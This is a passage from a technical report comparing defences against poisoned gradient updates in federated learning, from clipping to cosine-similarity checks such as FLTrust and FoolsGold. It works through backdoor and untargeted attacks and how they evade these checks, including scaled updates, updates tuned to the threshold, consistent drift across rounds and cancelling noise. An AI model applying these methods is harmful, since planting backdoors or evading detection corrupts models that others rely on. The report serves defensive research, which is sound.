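# Detecting poisoned gradient updates: statistical checks and learned checks compared

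## How a poisoned update enters shared training and what a check can look at

In federated learning, many machines train one model together while each keeps its own data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank's credit-risk models among the systems that use the method.

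Each participating machine, or client, sends a central server an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). The server combines these updates into the shared model. It never receives the data behind an update, so it cannot directly confirm that the client computed the update honestly. A client can therefore send an update that damages the model or plants a hidden behaviour in it, which researchers call poisoning. Some defences measure an update's length, direction or distance from the others. Others look for anomalies in a neural network's internal representation of the update or of the model it produces. How many poisoned updates either approach catches, and how many honest clients it rejects, depends heavily on what one assumes about the attacker and the data.

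### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model, $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own data, arrives at a local model $w_k$, and returns the difference $\delta_k = w_k - w_t$. In the simplest version the client takes a single step against the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest, so the update is one gradient with its sign reversed, multiplied by a step size. In the version that McMahan and colleagues call Federated Averaging, the client makes several passes over its data before replying, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. The server then averages:

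$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the selected clients, so a client with twice the data counts twice as much. Language models are trained with the same loop, but *FedLNS* (2026) notes that each update may then contain millions or billions of numbers.

Take a toy model with two parameters and ten clients with equal amounts of data, so that every weight is 1/10. Nine honest clients send $(3, 4)$. If the tenth did the same, the average would be $(3, 4)$. Suppose the tenth wants the average to come out as $(-3, 4)$. It needs ten times the result it wants, minus everyone else's contribution:

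$$10\cdot(-3, 4) - 9\cdot(3, 4) = (-57, 4)$$

With that one vector among the ten, the average is $(-3, 4)$. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single client can force any result, however many honest clients there are. ("Byzantine" is the older term from distributed computing for a machine that may send anything, through malice or a fault.) This vulnerability is why researchers are interested in checks and in alternatives to the mean as an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many updates into one.

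A server that inspected the updates would notice one as extreme as $(-57, 4)$. But the tenth client could send $(-3, 4)$ instead, which is no larger in norm than the honest updates. The average would then be $(2.4, 4)$, so the first parameter would move a fifth less than intended in this round, and the attacker may get to send another update in the next. Most attacks that get past checks make small changes like this.

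### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

An attacker can corrupt the data or the update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) defines data poisoning as an attack that alters a client's training data, which the client then trains on normally. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and can send any vector.

The distinction matters because training limits which updates are possible. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who writes the update by hand can set that value to 7, or tune the update to sit just inside whatever limit the server enforces. But this attacker has to break into the device, which isn't necessary for poisoning its data.

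Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, compared mislabelling the training data with manipulating the update, using one malicious client. Mislabelled data did not work, even when the client held about as many mislabelled examples as it had training data. A manipulated update made the shared model confidently classify one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker, while accuracy on other pictures stayed good. Many later attacks combine the two methods. Typically the client trains on poisoned data, then constrains or rescales the resulting update before sending it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put these "hybrid" attacks in their own category in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences.

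Attackers also have different goals. Untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs with a chosen feature, the trigger. The trigger may be an artificial mark, such as a small pattern of pixels in an image, or a natural feature. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) includes a test in which the attacker relabels green cars as birds; CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, contains 30 green cars.

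Opinions differ on whether backdoors or untargeted poisoning should worry people more. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 defence papers, calls backdoors much the weaker attack because they affect only a subset of inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that untargeted poisoning can go unnoticed for a long time, because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. That seems right for small losses, but a backdoor need not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs at all, so even a company that knew what accuracy to expect could miss it.

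### What the attacker controls and knows

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make fairly typical assumptions in *Two Heads Are Better than One*. The attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, can alter their data and updates at will, and knows the shared model but not the other clients' local models. The server is honest. Blanchard and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who sees every honest update before choosing its own, knows the aggregation rule, and coordinates all the malicious clients.

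Attacks vary widely in how much knowledge they need. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker needs only its own client to send random noise or an honest update with its signs reversed. Attacks that hide within the spread of the honest updates generally need an estimate of that spread, and many papers let the attacker read the honest updates to get it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular check it must pass. How well a check performs against attackers who don't know about it is weak evidence of how well it would perform against an adaptive attack.

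Khan and colleagues describe 20% malicious clients as a common benchmark, and use it themselves. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such figures are wildly unrealistic for phones, since an attacker with 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would control 250 million devices. They put the practical ceiling at about 0.1% of clients for poisoned data and 0.01% for manipulated updates, because the attacker must buy phones at about $25 each or rent a large botnet, evade anti-malware services, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share, but could probably also take over the server, and then no check run by the server would help.

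The argument is persuasive for phones and for untargeted poisoning, which is all the paper set out to cover. It is weaker for a consortium of ten hospitals, where a single dishonest member is already 10% of the participants. For that setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely instead on contracts and professionally maintained software to keep manipulated updates rare.

Nearly all of this work assumes that the server is honest. Exceptions include *PoCQ* (2026), which has no central server and has clients validate one another's updates, and *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studies a server that plants the backdoor itself. Even an honest server may not see individual updates, because some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

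### Length, direction and uneven data

The length, or norm, of an update is the ordinary Euclidean one:

$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. In the toy example the honest updates have length 5, the absurd $(-57, 4)$ has length 57.1, and $(-3, 4)$ has length 5 again. A limit on length, such as clipping, which shrinks any update that exceeds it, would therefore do nothing about $(-3, 4)$. Direction might. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

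$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Between $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, 4)$ it is 0.28, and between $(3, 4)$ and $(-57, 4)$ it is −0.54. Since the nine honest clients agree perfectly, with a similarity of 1, either outlier would be easy to spot.

In practice, honest clients do not agree even approximately, because each phone's data reflects its owner. McMahan and colleagues describe this using the error each client is trying to reduce. If training examples were assigned to clients at random, the error on one client's data would on average equal the error over everyone's data. Without random assignment, it can be an arbitrarily bad approximation. Each honest client then improves the model for its own examples, and the resulting updates point in different directions. Researchers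 call such data "non-iid" (not independent and identically distributed), but this report uses "uneven".

Lyu and colleagues test five kinds of uneven data: clients can have different proportions of each class, one main class each, only a few classes, different amounts of image noise, or very different amounts of data. Even without an attacker, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.8% with evenly distributed data to 63.2% when each client had just two classes. The larger problem for detection is that honest updates spread out towards the malicious ones. *GShield* (2025) also names this high variance among honest updates as a central difficulty.

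In *MARS* (2025), one pair of honest clients had a cosine similarity of −0.54, the same figure as for $(-57, 4)$ above, and another pair had 0.77. Updates from a backdoor attack built to look inconspicuous had a similarity of about −0.08 both to honest updates and to one another, so they were neither especially unlike the honest updates nor especially like each other. In the experiments of *STAR-FL* (2026), the poisoned updates resembled each other more than the honest ones did, but the smaller cluster was still not guaranteed to be the malicious one. A server that discarded the unusual updates would therefore sometimes discard updates from honest clients with unusual data.

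### Counting mistakes

The false positive rate is the number of honest updates a check rejects divided by the number of honest updates it examines. *OPFL* (2026) calls this ratio the "false rejection rate", and *FedDLAD* calls the rejection of honest updates "benign exclusion". Bhagoji and colleagues had already noted that a loose threshold lets poisoned updates through, while a tight one flags honest updates that differ only through natural variation in data and training.

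Whether a false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare attackers are. *FedRACE* (Yan, Yang and Du, 2025) reports that its check caught up to 99.3% of malicious clients with a false positive rate below 1.2%. At those rates, a server with 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, would catch up to 1,986 attackers and reject at most 96 honest clients. If only 0.01% were malicious, it would catch the one attacker and reject up to 120 honest clients. If a check tends to reject clients with unusual data, the model also loses examples that are already scarce in its training data.

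Papers usually measure the harm from a backdoor by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. This rate needs to be read alongside ordinary accuracy, since a server that rejected every update would keep backdoors out but learn nothing. Definitions also vary: *OPFL*, for instance, counts an attack as successful only if the submitted gradient passes the check and turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Lyu and colleagues count triggered test inputs that the final model puts in the attacker's class, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. For untargeted poisoning, papers mostly report only how far accuracy fell.

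### Statistical checks and learned checks

Bhagoji and colleagues observed that when an update arrives, the server can test whether it improves or worsens the model on a set of validation examples, and whether it differs statistically from the other updates. The accuracy test uses only the model's final answers, which a backdoor does not change on ordinary inputs. Most later defences have tried to use more of the information in the update.

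A statistical check computes quantities directly from the update's numbers, such as its length, its direction, its distance from other updates, and the spread of its entries. The server compares these with a fixed limit, with other clients' values, or with the same client's past values.

A learned check compares updates in a latent representation, the numbers inside a neural network that encode what it has extracted from its input. The network's input can be the update itself. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a defence for language models, trains a small classifier in advance on updates labelled benign or malicious, then runs it on the updates clients send. Alternatively, the server can add the update to the shared model and run a fixed set of inputs, the probe data, through the updated model. Lyu and colleagues use 50 such inputs, record the activations (the outputs of the network's internal units)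 at several layers, and compare them between clients. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses random noise as probe data, so the server needs no real examples.

The line between the two kinds of check is less sharp than the names suggest, because a learned check usually ends in a distance or a score as well. What changes is the space in which the server measures it. Hallaji and colleagues show this with a short derivation. Write $\phi(w)$ for the average activations of a model with parameters $w$ on the probe data. For a small update $\delta$,

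$$\|\phi(w + \delta) - \phi(w)\|^2 \approx \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each parameter affects each activation. The ordinary squared length is $\delta^\top\delta$, which treats all parameters alike. Suppose that, in the toy model, changing the first parameter by 1 moves the activations by 10, and changing the second by 1 moves them by 0.1. Then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have the same length, but one has a hundred times the effect of the other inside the model. That is a real advantage over plain length. It is also an advantage relative to the probe data, because $J$ depends on which inputs the server runs, and a change that matters only for inputs unlike the probes may barely register.

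Papers often call such measurements "semantic", which can mislead. (A "semantic backdoor" is a separate term for a backdoor with a natural trigger, like the green cars.) In *RBBD*, Poudel, Upadhyay and Upadhya credit their defence with "semantic understanding". Its "semantic deviation" is the average distance between the model's internal features before and after an update, measured on a clean validation set and rescaled by the mean and standard deviation of the scores. In Du, Yan and Yang's slides for *FedRACE*, "semantic deviation" means a statistical deviance computed from predicted class probabilities. Both are measurements in a learned representation, and neither determines what an update is meant to do.

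Poudel and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such measurements to work. They argue that a backdoor must shift the model's features on the attacked inputs by some minimum amount, or the model would still classify those inputs correctly. This is plausible, but it concerns the attacked inputs, and the score averages over clean ones. The paper adds a separate test on rare inputs partly for this reason. A large shift also does not imply an attack. An honest client that contributes the first night-time photographs may move the features as far as an attacker would, and the server cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

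## Checks on the size of an update

The simplest statistical check uses only an update's length. The server sets a threshold $\tau$ and either rejects every longer update or clips it, which means replacing the update $u$ with

$$\text{clip}(u) = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|u\|}\right)$$

An update within the threshold passes unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction, but its length becomes exactly $\tau$.

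In the toy example, where nine clients sent $(3, 4)$ and the tenth sent $(-57, 4)$, a threshold of $\tau = 5$ lets the honest updates through. Rejecting the tenth update leaves an average of $(3, 4)$. Clipping it to roughly $(-4.99, 0.35)$ gives an average of $(2.2, 3.6)$. Rejection does better here, but only because the attacker ignored the threshold. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can send an update of exactly that length, which neither method changes. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, therefore treat the two as equivalent against an informed attacker and study clipping. Clipping also lets the model use the direction of an honest client's long update, which rejection would discard.

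### Scaled updates

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) describes one of the first backdoor attacks on federated learning, and size checks are a natural defense against it. One client trains a backdoored model and tries to replace the shared model with it. Normally, averaging dilutes the client's update and later honest updates overwrite what is left. The attacker can offset the dilution by scaling up the update. If the update has a weight of 1/100 in the average, the attacker multiplies it by 100. As training converges, the honest updates largely cancel out, so the new shared model is approximately equal to the attacker's.

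When one malicious client attacked in a single round, the attack's success rate jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while ordinary accuracy was unaffected. The attack worked on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. Training on poisoned data without scaling the update failed in the same test. Bhagoji and colleagues used a similar method, called boosting, to get a sandal classified as a sneaker.

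The scaled update is 100 times as long as the one the client computed. If the server clips it back to its original length, averaging dilutes it just as it dilutes an unscaled poisoned update.

### Backdoors under clipping

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each with their own writing style and about 100 images. Each round included 30 clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client tried to make the model classify certain people's 7s as 1s, and it trained its update to stay within the clipping threshold. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 5 did not stop it, although adding a little random noise after clipping weakened it further.

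*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and got similar results. Without a defence, the attack success rate reached about 88% after 300 rounds. Clipping at a threshold of 5 and adding noise cut it to 16%. Clipping was less effective on text, where a threshold of 10 left success rates of 60% to 70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments.

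Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that a scaled attack could survive clipping in word prediction if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the 1,000 clients in a round. At a threshold of 15, five of their ten backdoor sentences needed longer updates than the limit allowed, but others still worked well. Thresholds low enough to make the attack ineffective also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Setting a threshold is difficult partly because backdoors need updates of different lengths. In one set of tests, a backdoor sentence needed an update of length 53. Changing one of its words lowered this to about 27, and changing a different word instead raised it to about 90. A threshold that blocks one backdoor may therefore be far too loose to block another.

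*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst result for clipping. One malicious client among 20 scaled its update to exactly the clipping threshold and achieved a 90.5% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, while the model kept 87.9% ordinary accuracy. Without any defence, the attack success rate was 99.6%. The paper reports that one such client was enough at any threshold that let the model learn properly. The attacker could read every honest update, but rescaling to the threshold requires knowing only the threshold, so the result does not seem to depend much on that access.

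This is hard to reconcile fully with Sun and colleagues' success. The attacker's share was 5% in one case and 3.3% in the other, which seems too small a difference to matter much. The datasets and models also differed. Another possible reason is that honest clients in the digit experiment could hold correctly labelled examples of the 7s under attack, and training on them helps to undo the backdoor. Honest clients can't provide this correction when the trigger is an artificial mark that is absent from their data.

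### Small movements that add up

Clipping does give the server a guarantee about each round. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious, and that the server gives every client equal weight. Write $M$ for the set of malicious clients. Their combined effect on the average is at most

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} \text{clip}(u_i)\right\| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M}\|\text{clip}(u_i)\| \le \frac{m\tau}{n}$$

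They reach this limit if all their updates have length $\tau$ and point the same way. With $m = 10$, $n = 100$ and $\tau = 1$, they can move the average by 0.1.

The guarantee does not restrict which way they push in the next round. If they keep to one direction, the movements add up to as much as $50 \times 0.1 = 5$ after 50 rounds, which is five times the length of the longest update the server would accept from anybody. If they pick a new random direction each round, the total is typically only about $\sqrt{50} \times 0.1 \approx 0.7$. Keeping to one direction therefore moves the model up to about seven times as far here, and the ratio grows with longer training.

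The figure of 5 is an upper bound because honest clients' gradients point towards reversing the drift once it raises the error on their data. 90 honest clients can move the average by up to 0.9 per round, but their updates counteract only changes that make the model worse on their own data, and a backdoor need not do that. The bound also assumes that the server weights all clients equally. If it weights them by the number of training examples they report, a client can gain influence by exaggerating that number, a flaw that Fenaux and colleagues point out in another defence.

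In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that attackers can coordinate their updates over time and eventually make training diverge, even if an aggregation rule limits their influence in every round. Their remedy combines repeated clipping with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Momentum smooths out the random variation in honest updates, which makes it harder for attackers to hide. However, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) argues that momentum also helps the attacker. It makes honest updates similar from one round to the next, so an attack constructed at right angles to them also tends to keep its direction, and its effects accumulate.

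### PoisonedFL and the attempts to stop it

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) built an untargeted attack, PoisonedFL, around this accumulation. They first examined why two older attacks did little lasting damage on MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits. They recorded whether the malicious clients were trying to raise or lower each parameter, and how often that direction changed between rounds. For long stretches, more than a third of the parameters switched direction from one round to the next, so each round undid part of the previous one. One attack did serious damage during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when only about 10% switched, but the model recovered as that share rose.

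PoisonedFL instead picks a random direction at the start and keeps it. Its fake clients have no training data, cannot read honest updates and do not know which defence the server uses. The experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth taking part in each round. When the server used clipping, the error rate on MNIST rose from 2.3% to 90.3%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 35.0% to 90.0%. Five older attacks that could read every honest update never raised the MNIST error above 7% under the same defence.

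A crude version of PoisonedFL that sent enormous updates did about as well against clipping as the more careful version, because the server shortened the updates but preserved their direction. The crude version did much worse against rules that discard whole updates.

Xie and colleagues then tried three defences designed for their own attack:

- The server counted how often the signs of each client's update changed between consecutive rounds, and removed the group of clients whose signs changed least. This caught the fake clients accurately until the attacker began to reverse a small, random share of the signs. Detection then fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the model.
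- The server looked for clients whose updates were unusually close to one another over several rounds. Adding noise to the fake updates defeated this, even though the server knew how many fake clients there were.
- The server rescaled the model's total movement since the start of training to a fixed length. This reduced the error rate but left it high, since the model had still moved in the attacker's direction.

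The sign check also has the practical drawback of needing updates from the same client in consecutive rounds. A server that samples a tenth of its clients at random will seldom have them.

The threat from PoisonedFL depends on how many fake clients an attacker can add. On CIFAR-10, adding fake clients equal to 5% of the honest ones broke six of the eight defences, including clipping. FLAME, which combines clipping with clustering, was one of the two it did not break. Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling of 0.01% for manipulated updates rests largely on the price of phones, but Xie and colleagues point out that a laptop can emulate many of them. Whether the ceiling holds therefore depends on whether the server can tell an emulated phone from a real one. At 0.01%, the bound above limits the average movement to 0.0001 per round for $\tau = 1$, or 0.1 after 1,000 rounds, so clipping would be a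 fairly strong defence. Xie and colleagues also concede that their attack is harder to carry out against a small group of verified banks or hospitals.

### Setting the threshold

Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing $\tau$, and no method is obviously right. A fixed value has to work for all of training, but honest updates tend to be larger in early rounds, when the model is still learning common patterns. A value high enough for those rounds can let through large poisoned updates later.

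The server can instead recompute the threshold from each round's updates, often using their median length. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median and shortens any update above it to the length of the shortest update. Up to half of the updates can exceed the median, so this rule could shorten nearly half of the honest updates in a round without attackers. A single very short update would also make the cut more severe for every update above the median. Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided against a median threshold in their tests because it greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

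A server that wants to keep most honest contributions has to set the threshold near the top of the honest range. Rejecting everything above the 95th percentile of honest lengths gives a false positive rate of 5%, and the rejected clients may be the ones with the most unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate a threshold set this way by training a few ordinary models and measuring their updates. In systems that clip for privacy, the server sends the limit to every client. Attackers can also split a backdoor between several clients so that each update has a normal length. When five of 100 clients in a round did this, the attack success rate reached 50%.

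Noise added for privacy makes length even less informative. In some systems, each client adds random noise to its update before sending it. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ parameters, the noise has length about $s\sqrt{d}$, which is 1 for a million parameters and $s = 0.001$. Two updates of length 0.5 and 1 would then arrive with lengths of about 1.12 and 1.41, so the second would be only about a quarter longer than the first instead of twice as long.

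In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such noise can also hide a backdoor from defences that check much more than an update's length. Malicious clients that added the noise as instructed were hard to detect, but the noise weakened their backdoor, while those that skipped it kept a strong backdoor but were easier to detect. The paper's attack avoids this trade-off by coordinating the malicious clients' noise so that it cancels when the server combines the updates. Each update still resembles an ordinary noisy one, and the attack's success rate averaged 90.3% against six defences.

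### Large updates without an attacker

Faulty hardware can produce far longer updates than any careful attacker would send. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in a graphics processor's calculations while it trained language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The length of the gradient before clipping stayed near 2 in most runs, but some faults in the gradient computation raised it to between 100 and $10^{19}$, and a few made it infinite. Hardware faults also occur in real training, and the paper cites a report from Meta of six incidents in 54 days.

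Even so, a jump in gradient length was not enough to identify a harmful update, because healthy training produces such jumps too. Altenbernd and colleagues therefore based their detector mainly on sudden changes in the size of the step that the training algorithm applied to the parameters. They used jumps in gradient length only to adjust the detector's sensitivity. When the detector raised an alarm, the machine recomputed the step. For the smallest model, the injected faults raised the final error measure from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. At the sensitivity they chose, the detector raised no false alarms in fault-free runs. Higher sensitivity caught more faults but caused more unnecessary recomputation.

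Clipping limited most of the damage, but when an update's length was infinite, the factor $\tau/\|u\|$ became zero and the entire step contributed nothing. A server that clips each client's update separately loses only the faulty client's work. Many large training runs combine the gradients from all machines before clipping, so one fault could cancel every machine's work for that step. Altenbernd and colleagues raise this possibility but tested only a single processor.

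In federated learning, an honest client with a defective chip may therefore send the longest update in the round, while the attacker's update passes the check. The server should still discard the corrupted update, but it should not ban the client as malicious. Inside one company's data centre, repeating the calculation can show whether a hardware fault caused the abnormal update. Recomputation is much less useful when the server does not trust the client, because the server lacks the data to repeat the calculation and a malicious client can send a more normal-looking update the second time.

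## Checks on the direction of an update

The toy update $(-3, 4)$ passes clipping unchanged, but its cosine similarity of 0.28 to the honest update could reveal that it is poisoned. An attacker can't raise the similarity by scaling up the update, because that doesn't change its direction. Defences that use cosine similarity differ mainly in what they compare an update with: an update the server computes, the other clients' updates, or the current model.

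### How much room a cosine test leaves

Let $h$ be the honest direction and $p$ a direction at right angles to it, both with length 1. Suppose an attacker sends $u = h + rp$, so that the perpendicular part is $r$ times as long as the honest part. Then $u \cdot h = 1$ and $\|u\| = \sqrt{1 + r^2}$, which gives

$$\cos(u, h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

If the server accepts any cosine of at least $c$, the attacker can make $r$ as large as $\sqrt{1/c^2 - 1}$. At that maximum, after the server rescales the update to length 1, the honest part has length $c$ and the perpendicular part has length $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$.

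| Lowest accepted cosine | Largest $r$ | Honest part after rescaling | Perpendicular part after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 4.90 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

(The two parts are the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so their squares add up to 1 but their lengths don't.)

Even with a strict cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, the part of an accepted update perpendicular to the reference direction can be up to 44% of the update's length. At a threshold of 0.2, it can be up to 98%, and in a model with a million parameters the attacker can choose from 999,999 independent perpendicular directions.

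A server would set the threshold as low as 0.2 only because honest clients with uneven data disagree so much. Their updates may also be mostly perpendicular to the shared direction, but the perpendicular parts largely cancel when the server averages them. Suppose that 100 clients send updates of length 1, each with a cosine of 0.2 to the shared direction and therefore a perpendicular part of length 0.98. The average moves 0.2 in the shared direction. If 80 of the clients are honest and their perpendicular parts are random, those parts together contribute only about $0.98 \times \sqrt{80}/100 \approx 0.09$. If the other 20 are malicious and all choose the same perpendicular direction, they contribute $0.98 \times 20/100 \approx 0.20$, which moves the model about as far in their chosen direction as all 100 clients move it in the shared one.

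### Comparing each update with the server's own

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small, clean dataset of its own, typically 100 examples. In each round the server trains on this data just as a client would, which produces a reference update $g_0$. It then scores each client's update $g_i$ by its cosine similarity to the reference, replacing negative values with zero:

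$$s_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

Finally, the server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, using the scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

In the toy example, suppose the server's own update is also $(3, 4)$. The huge update $(-57, 4)$ has a negative cosine with it, so its score is zero and the average is $(3, 4)$, the same as without the attacker. If the attacker is more careful and sends $(-3, 4)$, that update gets a score of 0.28 and the average becomes about $(2.82, 4)$. Plain averaging gave $(2.4, 4)$, so FLTrust removes about 70% of the shift the attacker caused.

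Both the zeroing and the rescaling are necessary. On unevenly distributed MNIST digits, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, FLTrust kept the error rate at 5% to 6% under all five attacks that Cao and colleagues tried. When they kept negative scores instead of setting them to zero, the error rate was 28% even without an attack. When they left out the rescaling, a backdoor attack with scaled updates raised the error rate to 94%. A model that the server trained only on its own 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, so using the clients' data reduced errors even under attack.

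Weighting by the cosine also makes extreme updates less attractive to an attacker. An update with cosine $c$ has a weight proportional to $c$ and a perpendicular part of length $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, so its weighted perpendicular part is proportional to $c\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. This is about 0.2 at $c = 0.2$ and peaks at 0.5 when $c \approx 0.71$, an angle of 45 degrees. Uneven data weakens this protection by lowering honest clients' cosines. If 80 honest clients have a cosine of 0.2 and 20 malicious ones have a cosine of 0.71, the malicious clients get 47% of the total weight.

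The server's data also has to resemble the clients' data. On CIFAR-10, where each class normally makes up 10% of the examples, Cao and colleagues took a growing share of the server's data from a single class. When that share reached 60%, the error rate under their adaptive attack was 68%, compared with 20% when the server's data was representative. At 80%, the error rate was 90% even with no attacker, which is no better than guessing.

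With representative data, the adaptive attack did little damage, even though the attacker knew every honest update and the server's reference. This is stronger evidence than most defences have, but the attack was untargeted. The only backdoor attack tested relied on scaled updates, which the rescaling is designed to neutralise. Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes an error function with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to server examples, so it is very loose for a large model and 100 examples.

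### Reducing the weight of clients that resemble each other

The 20 malicious clients in the earlier calculation all sent the same update, and a server can look for that. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, proposed a defence called FoolsGold that does so. A sybil is one of several fake identities controlled by one attacker. In their first experiment, ten honest clients each held examples of one digit, and the fake clients held 1s labelled as 7s. One fake client made the shared model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two raised this to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest client that had any 1s.

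FoolsGold's server proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up all the updates each client has sent so far, which smooths out random variation between rounds.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these totals.
3. It reduces some similarities to protect honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. If client A's closest match is weaker than client B's, the server scales down the similarity it counts against A.
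4. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and then pushes them towards 0 or 1.

FoolsGold doesn't require an estimate of the number of malicious clients, which may even be in the majority. It stopped an attack by 990 sybils when only ten clients were honest. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold cannot detect a single malicious client, because that client has no accomplices with similar updates, and they suggest combining it with another defence.

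In the toy example, FoolsGold makes the average worse. It gives the nine honest clients a weight of zero because their updates agree perfectly, and it gives the attacker a weight of 1. The new average is $(-3, 4)$, the update the attacker sent.

Honest updates are never identical in practice, and Fung and colleagues report attack success rates below 1% even when every client's data came from the same distribution. But in *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) assigned CIFAR-10 images to clients at random and found that the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs despite FoolsGold. Ordinary accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 92.2% in training without an attack. On Reddit posts, where each client had a different user's writing, FoolsGold blocked the backdoor completely. Uneven data seems to help FoolsGold, although it makes most other direction checks less reliable.

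Sybils can also make their updates less similar. Fung and colleagues tested pairs that added opposite noise to their updates, so that the noise cancelled in the sum. This hid the sybils when the server compared every parameter, but not when it compared only the roughly 10% with the most influence on the model's output. Restricting the comparison to 1% of the parameters made honest clients look like sybils too, and accuracy began to fall. In another test, sybils could evade FoolsGold by sending poisoned updates only when their histories were sufficiently dissimilar. At the strictest setting described, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each honest client with opposing data, whereas slightly more than one would have been enough against plain averaging.

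### Attacks that are neither too different nor too similar

FLTrust gives little weight to updates that differ too much from the server's own, while FoolsGold gives little weight to clients whose updates are too similar to each other. A server could apply both tests, but an attacker could still pass them by sending poisoned updates that are close enough to the server's and different enough from each other.

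Suppose each malicious client sends an update of length 1 with three parts at right angles to each other. One part, of length $a$, follows the honest direction, and another, of length $b$, follows a harmful direction that all the malicious clients share. The rest is padding in a direction that no other client uses. The update's cosine with the honest direction is $a$, and the cosine between two malicious updates is $a^2 + b^2$. If the server requires the first cosine to be at least 0.2 and the second to be at most 0.5, the attackers can pass both checks with $a = 0.2$ and $b = \sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.68$.

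Adding the similarity limit therefore reduces the shared harmful part from 98% of the update's length to 68%. The server could lower the limit further, but honest clients with similar data would then fail too. One pair of honest clients in *MARS* had a cosine of 0.77, already well above 0.5. The limit does not constrain a malicious client acting alone.

### Clustering, then clipping and noise

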